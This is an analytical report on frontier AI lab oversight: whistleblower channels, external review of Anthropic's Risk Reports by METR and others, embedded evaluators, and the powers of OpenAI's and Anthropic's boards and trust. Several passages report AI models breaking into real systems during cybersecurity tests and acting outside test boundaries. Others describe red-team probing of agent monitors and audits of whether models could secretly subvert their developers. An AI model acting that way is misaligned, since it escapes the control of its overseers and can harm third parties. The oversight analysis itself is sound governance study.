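Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If an agreement contains such a clause, people must remain free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists, since outsiders can't object to a clause they don't know about. Employees can check this promise by reading their own contracts, which makes it one of the easiest commitments in the policy to verify. The promise doesn't release them from ordinary confidentiality duties,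 so an engineer could say that Anthropic ignored a danger but might not be free to publish the test results that prove it.

Anthropic has a separate policy with more detail on reporting. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that AIWI described as not yet public. On AIWI's reading, people at partner organisations that do research or test models can apparently use the channel too, and anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Anthropic's March 2026 update added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal option should help an employee who is unsure whether a skipped test broke the rules and doesn't want to accuse anyone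 yet.

Because of this narrow scope, an employee who believes that a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the procedures has no breach to report. As Anthropic has made its policy more flexible, for example by dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, it has also left fewer decisions that staff can report as violations.

### Other companies' channels

The table compares Anthropic's current clause with the clauses that SaferAI quotes from four other frameworks. The scores are for "speak-up culture", and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2. The other seven companies scored 10% or less.

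| Company | Anonymity | Protection from retaliation | Other provisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Yes | Yes | Choice of recipients, limits on non-disparagement terms | 90% |
| G42 | Yes | Not in the quoted clause | Defined channels and a prompt response | 90% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Uses the company's existing channels | 75% |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not in the quoted clause | Yes | Covers reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | 75% |
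| OpenAI, version 2 | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Promises to track reports and investigate them appropriately | 25% |

Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic made a commitment on non-disparagement terms. xAI's clause was unusual in protecting people who report concerns to the government, which helps when the company ignores internal reports.

OpenAI's low score may understate the protection its staff have, because its framework refers them to a separate Raising Concerns Policy that SaferAI didn't grade. Microsoft's reference to its existing reporting channels is more useful than its reference to its existing auditors, because an employee can decide to use a general channel for a concern about AI but can't decide what the auditors will examine.

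### Legal protection in California

Employees who report violations are safer if the law also protects them, because a company can change its own promises. California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish frameworks, prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting or using contracts to stop them. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem.

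The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers concerns that Anthropic's channel does not, because it applies even if everyone followed the framework.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

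These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears that the company hid a test result probably doesn't, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, applies to all staff.

### Evidence of use

None of the five companies in the table appears to have published how many reports its channel has received or what came of them. Under its policy, Anthropic must tell the board about a serious confirmed breach and "may" tell the public. If Anthropic announces nothing for a year, there may have been no serious breaches, staff may not have trusted the channel, or the company may have kept a confirmed breach to itself. An annual count of reports received, investigated and confirmed would help outsiders tell these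 cases apart, and in a company with thousands of employees it would be unlikely to identify anyone.

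## External review: what outsiders are allowed to check

When a company publishes nothing about its reporting channel, the public can only guess why. An outsider with access to the company's records could find out. But developers use phrases like "third-party assessment" for activities ranging from consulting a biologist for an afternoon to opening internal files to investigators, and most of these would not let an outsider answer that kind of question.

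### Four kinds of external review

| Activity | Access it needs | What a favourable result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting experts | Whatever the company chooses to show them | The experts saw no problem in that material |
| Testing a model or its safeguards | The model, preferably including a version without safeguards, and enough time and computing power | These testers did not find the danger with these methods |
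| Compliance audit | Minutes, emails and other records of decisions, and interviews with staff | The company followed its stated procedure |
| Audit of the risk judgement | All the evidence behind the decision, and the right to ask for more | Informed outsiders agree with the company's conclusion |

A company might conclude that its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. A consultant might find the company's list of dangerous tasks sensible, testers might fail to get useful instructions out of the model, and compliance auditors might confirm that the right committee received the right report before the release. The company could still be wrong, for instance because every test used written questions while the model was best at correcting experiments from photographs. An auditor of the risk judgement is most likely to notice this, because their job is to ask whether the evidence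 supports the conclusion. Even they can't prove that the model is safe, since they may overlook the same things as the company or not know about a test it withheld.

Testing gives stronger evidence when it finds weaknesses than when it finds none. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If the testers had found nothing, they would have shown only that one or two capable people could not find a weakness in three weeks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has a similar worry about tests of models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), he says it is very hard to make sure the results mean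 much outside the test setting.

### What companies have promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI gave G42 a score of 90% for promising annual external audits. It gave Anthropic 75% for outside reviews of whether the company had followed its own procedures, and OpenAI 50% for having outsiders test its safeguards and security.

The scores are hard to compare because the companies promised different kinds of external review. Anthropic's reviewers could have checked whether a safety report reached the chief executive on time, but not whether its conclusion was sensible. OpenAI's testers could have found that a safeguard failed, but they could not have learned whether leadership had ignored a warning about it. Outsiders can notice if a company misses an annual audit like G42's, but the audit's value depends on what the auditors are allowed to question.

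SaferAI also looked for a commitment not to interfere with outsiders' findings, and none of the twelve frameworks contained one. Without such a commitment, a company can commission an audit and withhold a damaging result.

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promises to pay a third party to check, about once a year, whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This compliance audit excludes "substantive outcomes". Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing the result, so the public may not learn whether it was favourable.

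OpenAI has described external review mainly as testing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add to the evidence about their abilities and safeguards. That definition leaves out the company's own conduct. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also covers model evaluations and advises on how to make their results valid.

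### When Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to outsiders

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy introduced something closer to an audit of the risk judgement. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The public version is redacted, but in a full external review, outsiders receive a version that omits only what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their assessment.

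Anthropic asks external reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. This comes close to the commitment SaferAI could not find in any earlier framework.

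Anthropic has to arrange a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and its public version must leave out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Review is therefore not required for a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold, or for a complete report on any model, however capable. The second exemption is easier to defend because other researchers can check a complete report themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review when the two conditions are not met.

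Anthropic's provisions on external review don't require it to answer criticism, correct the report or delay a release. By the time outsiders receive the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it and sent it to the board and the trust. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust complete theirs. Under the five-part test, the external review clause has an actor, a trigger, a duty and a public record, but it doesn't have an effect.

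The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the extra transparency of these documents, but observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### What METR found in 2026

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, with varying access. For its first review, METR (2025) read an unredacted report on the risk that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work, read an internal team's draft critique, and interviewed key employees. For the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of that report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

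METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) best shows what an audit of a risk judgement can add. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR examined the survey questions themselves.

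The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Employees also read in the survey's introduction that their answers would help rule a stricter safety level in or out, which may have nudged them towards ruling it out.

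Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence that one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate.

METR wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make in reply. In the second, it dropped its objection to that sentence and one minor criticism, but kept the rest. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. On the report's evidence alone, it would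 probably have disagreed.

A compliance audit would probably have missed all of this. The survey took place, staff wrote the report and the right executives could approve it, so an auditor could have checked off every procedure even though the main piece of evidence was weak.

METR's review was also slow, taking about nine weeks from its start on 6 March to publication on 8 May, whereas Anthropic's policy is to request reviewers' comments within 30 days. By 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

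### The November assessment

METR had much better access for two documents it published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the finding that drew the most attention was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

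METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind the finding on speed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

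Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including how well the company is meeting its policy.

Anthropic's policy makes external review compulsory for "highly capable" models. A model can qualify if AI progress has reached double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment in which Ajeya Cotra of METR says this has probably happened. But the review is required only if Anthropic itself concludes that the threshold has been crossed. A company that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could interpret ambiguous evidence as falling short of the threshold, and the outsiders best placed to disagree could publish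 their objections but not trigger the review.

### Who selects, pays and edits the reviewers

An expert with full access may still hold back if a harsh review would cost them money or future work. Anthropic requires that organisations reviewing its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company, and that the people involved aren't related to its employees, living with them or in a relationship with them. Reviewers also shouldn't come from teams whose success depends entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval.

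METR's *Featured Research* says that METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free usage. METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It therefore doesn't depend on fees from the companies it assesses, but it still needs them to grant access, which gives a reviewer in its position some reason to stay on good terms with them.

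Accenture, a consulting firm, is in a weaker position. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with the firm's AI business Faculty leading the work, and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client's fees, but a damning report could harm that joint business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess.

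Control over publication can also compromise a review. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of May and 20 October, but it redacted nothing from either. In November, it redacted most of the key evidence from an assessment for which it had given METR far more material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company has less to redact when it shows reviewers less.

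The power to veto a review is worse than the power to redact it, even if the veto is never used, because reviewers who know that the company can suppress the whole report may soften a criticism to save the rest. If the veto is used, the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed, so a run of fairly favourable ones may be misleading. For the May review, Anthropic at least allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report.

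### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can look for problems that a written report leaves out, for example by following a training run or asking an engineer why a test changed.

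Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

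Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most serious subjects in the report. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

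According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

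### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's agreement has the most published detail and is useful to compare with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
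| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this |
| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, and restrictions on what employees say |

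Apollo will check specific claims, such as the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This goes beyond earlier testing because OpenAI uses these claims to argue that its models are safe, so Apollo is auditing part of the risk judgement. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against errors and rumours. But asking for confirmation could reveal to OpenAI what an employee told Apollo, which may discourage an engineer from mentioning that a colleague cut a test short.

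In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals give OpenAI employees particular reason to be cautious, and evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff think talking to them is risky.

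The other agreements are narrower still. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward), and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that only employees use. Goodfire will help monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is more like consulting than an audit.

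thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, since evaluators have no access to Slack, the staff messaging system, and can speak only to certain employees. He also observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This seems the most serious gap. OpenAI presents the agreements as honouring the voluntary White House accord of September, but they don't include a compliance audit.

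### Proposed standards for auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI could offer such different terms partly because there is no common standard for embedded evaluators. The most ambitious proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. It calls for auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify companies' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. These audits would cover both compliance and the risk judgement.

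MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the framework also defines four AI Assurance Levels. Levels would be useful because "independently audited" can mean anything from a short visit to months inside the company. Both commercial and nonprofit auditors could do the work, so it would not depend entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise.

METR proposed more specific terms the day before Anthropic's October announcement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be especially useful at OpenAI because evaluators could hear about a problem and then look for documents that prove it.

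None of these proposals binds a company that doesn't adopt it, although Illinois will require independent compliance audits of the largest developers from 2028.

### Confidentiality, security and scarce expertise

McCandlish says Anthropic made the redactions because the information is commercially sensitive and because explaining exactly what speeds up its research could help rivals go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. The second reason is serious, because safety and transparency do conflict here. But both are reasons to keep evidence from the public, not from a reviewer who has agreed to keep it secret, and neither justifies a veto over the reviewer's conclusions.

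An external review can be published without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Secrecy can also protect the evaluator. A company that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them, and a government may be unwilling to reveal classified ones. AVERI took part in a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. Google DeepMind staff expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies.

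Some recent evidence supports the security objection. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted outside the intended boundaries of tests run by two external partners. Some such tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, so a mistake by the tester can harm third parties.

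Preparing for outside review can also reveal what a company has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that its search had overlooked. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found before METR had examined them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

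The dangers also depend on the kind of review. Testing a model without safeguards requires strict controls, and an audit of the risk judgement may involve valuable research secrets. A compliance audit is much less risky because, like an internal governance audit, it doesn't require access to the model.

Few specialists can judge whether a safety report is right, but a compliance audit doesn't require their skills. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A compliance auditor, however, needs to establish whether a committee received a report before a release, which is ordinary work for an audit firm. OpenAI could commission that audit now without taking any of the specialists' time.

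## Oversight by boards and trusts

Auditors and outside evaluators can report that a chief executive ignored a warning, but they can't overrule the decision. At most companies, only the board of directors has the authority to do that. Many frameworks mention board oversight, but the phrase can mean anything from reading a quarterly report to cancelling a release.

### From being informed to dismissing management

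Directors, like internal reviewers, may have the power to advise on a release, approve it or veto it. Some have only a right to information, and may not learn about a release until afterwards. Others can withdraw a model already on sale or dismiss the people who released it.

| Power | Who holds it | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Magic's board, through quarterly reports; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, through Risk Reports | The companies' frameworks |
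| To be consulted | Anthropic's board, on the choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic's framework |
| To approve | Naver's board or risk committee, on risks that reach it; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, on safety and security | Naver's framework; OpenAI's agreement with California |
| To stop or reverse | OpenAI's committee, which can halt a release; OpenAI's board, which can reverse leadership's decisions | The same agreement; OpenAI's framework |
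| To dismiss | OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's trust, which can both remove company directors | The companies' corporate structures |

An oversight body can have one of the strongest powers but lack intermediate ones. Anthropic's trust receives information about the company's risks and can replace directors, but it can't delay a release. Similarly, the board committee promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could have strong powers or only receive information.

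### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit and the company it controls, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The company took this form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed that the nonprofit stop overseeing the business.

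The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees how the company develops and deploys models. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that a model has reached the High threshold before stopping it.

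The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This should be stronger than the power to halt, because a release that needs approval can't go ahead if the committee does nothing. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't explained which actions count as safety and security matters. If the contract covered only public releases, the committee would have had no right to approve the tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

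Several other conditions affect how freely the committee can act:

- On safety and security, its members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year of the restructuring, a second director must also sit only on the nonprofit's board.
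- The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

The rule about financial interests is hard to enforce because nobody can see a director's motives. But an email in which a director wrote that a delay would upset investors would be evidence of a breach. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework at any time, but it needs the attorney general's written consent to end the California memorandum.

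There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee's requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

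Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two delays are such evidence and weaken his objection, though the public doesn't know which models were delayed or for how long. It also isn't clear what would have happened if management had refused. The word "request" could describe either an order from a body that can halt releases or an appeal from one that can't.

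The 凤凰网 news item *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what the committee examined before approving Astra's release, so outsiders can't tell how careful the review was.

### Naver's board and the people who brief it

Naver's framework gives the final decision on risks to the board or its risk committee. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored this clause 90% for board oversight, the same score it gave OpenAI's committee.

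OpenAI's 90% score is defensible on the wording alone, because most boards don't get a final decision. The score also applies to the April 2025 framework, which predates the attorneys general's conditions.

Naver's board makes the final decision on risks, but a working group decides which risks to raise with it. Suppose the group concludes that a new model's ability to write malicious software is modest and not worth the directors' time. The board would then not consider that risk. This could happen even if the group hides nothing, because people who have worked on a model for months may honestly underestimate what it can do.

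Naver could fix this by letting someone outside the working group set the agenda, or by sending the board every evaluation result above a fixed score. The clause also leaves open whether the full board or the risk committee decides, but this matters less as long as one of them always does. OpenAI's committee has an advantage because its chair can attend the company's board meetings and hear about problems there. The two arrangements deserve similar marks for formal power, but I expect OpenAI's committee to find its power easier to use.

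### What directors need in order to use their power

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier observe in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information. OpenAI's committee has the same problem. Kolter is entitled to the information the company shares with its own directors, but this right doesn't help him if engineers find that test agents have been secretly accessing the internet and nobody tells the company's board. The committee could investigate on its own, but it would need a reason to look. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its models.

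Staff could do some of this oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit has hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone there oversees the company full-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though its committee can stop the company's releases.

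The California memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But almost all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a board they belong to.

The condition about a second separate director was meant to reduce this overlap. By early September 2026, OpenAI had not designated one. It had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

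Then Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano's (2026) *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* doesn't mention a seat on the company's board. If he has none, his appointment meets Delaware's condition of two directors who serve only the nonprofit. California's stricter wording requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

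Christiano has expertise that few directors have. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, and later founded a research centre that studies whether models might threaten the people who build them. He puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A director with these views seems unlikely to approve a release without scrutiny, and he can probably tell when a technical answer is evasive. But he advises outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, and they cannot verify the committee's deliberations.

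The committee would also be more dependable if it had to meet before a release, which the memorandum does not require. Kolter spoke in court of a "final review", so the committee probably does meet in practice. OpenAI could make this a rule by promising not to release any model at the High threshold until the committee has received the Safety Advisory Group's written advice, met to discuss it and recorded a decision. If that already happens, OpenAI would have to change almost nothing to keep the promise.

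### The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has once used the strongest power in the table, the power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Its right to do this was hardly in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

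The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. Many employees had a financial reason to side with him because they owned stakes whose value depended on the company's success. The directors also gave the public few details of what he had done. The board might have held out longer if it had explained its decision or prepared staff and the main investor for it, but one episode isn't enough to establish that it would have won.

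Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later effort to restructure, in which the nonprofit nearly lost control of the company, to the board's removal of Altman and his return.

The episode shows that formal power isn't enough, but it is a better argument against relying on dismissal than against board power in general. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens all employees' jobs and savings. Few engineers would resign over a three-week delay to a model, which threatens neither, and this may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance. A board that can only dismiss people will usually do nothing, because its only alternative is to start a crisis.

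### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It says the trust's arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust mostly receives information. It gets the Risk Reports and, according to DEV Community's *The Filing*, regular safety briefings. It also has a say over external reviews, but neither this nor the information it receives allows the trustees to delay a model.

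The trustees' main power comes from the company's share structure. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. If the trustees conclude from a Risk Report that a model already on sale is dangerous, they can urge the directors to withdraw it. If the directors refuse, the trustees can replace those they elected. The new directors can then order a withdrawal or dismiss the chief executive, but the model might have been in use for weeks by the time they meet. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the trust has no direct power to dismiss him.

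The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding a majority of the shareholder vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the board could split three against three, leaving the deciding vote to a director acceptable to both sides.

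Anthropic's directors also have different duties from OpenAI's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's aim of balancing its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its public mission. An Anthropic director may therefore count lost revenue as a reason against a delay, while an OpenAI director may not do so on safety questions.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving that products are safe before selling them, which should help. But neither man specializes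 in AI, so they depend on others to tell them when a safety argument is weak.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) raise a different complaint in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. They call the trust innovative but nearly opaque. They object that its governing agreement isn't public, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it. The short terms leave trustees in a much weaker position if renewal depends on the company's goodwill than if it depends only on the other trustees'.

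### What the stock market listings change

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The filings explain how the trust's powers fit with everyone else's, which resolves part of the complaint about opacity.

Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, so Dario Amodei can't decide alone. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the recent listing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands.

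This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases. An outside shareholder who thinks a safety delay is too expensive can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. But the structure also protects the company from shareholders who want more caution, and the founders themselves run the business that a safety decision would slow. The trust is the only outside body with much leverage over the founders, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing them to overrule the trust if the employees join them. On his reading, Anthropic's staff could help do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023.

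The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. If the account of the seventh director is right, a senior manager will help choose the person who casts the deciding vote on management's conduct.

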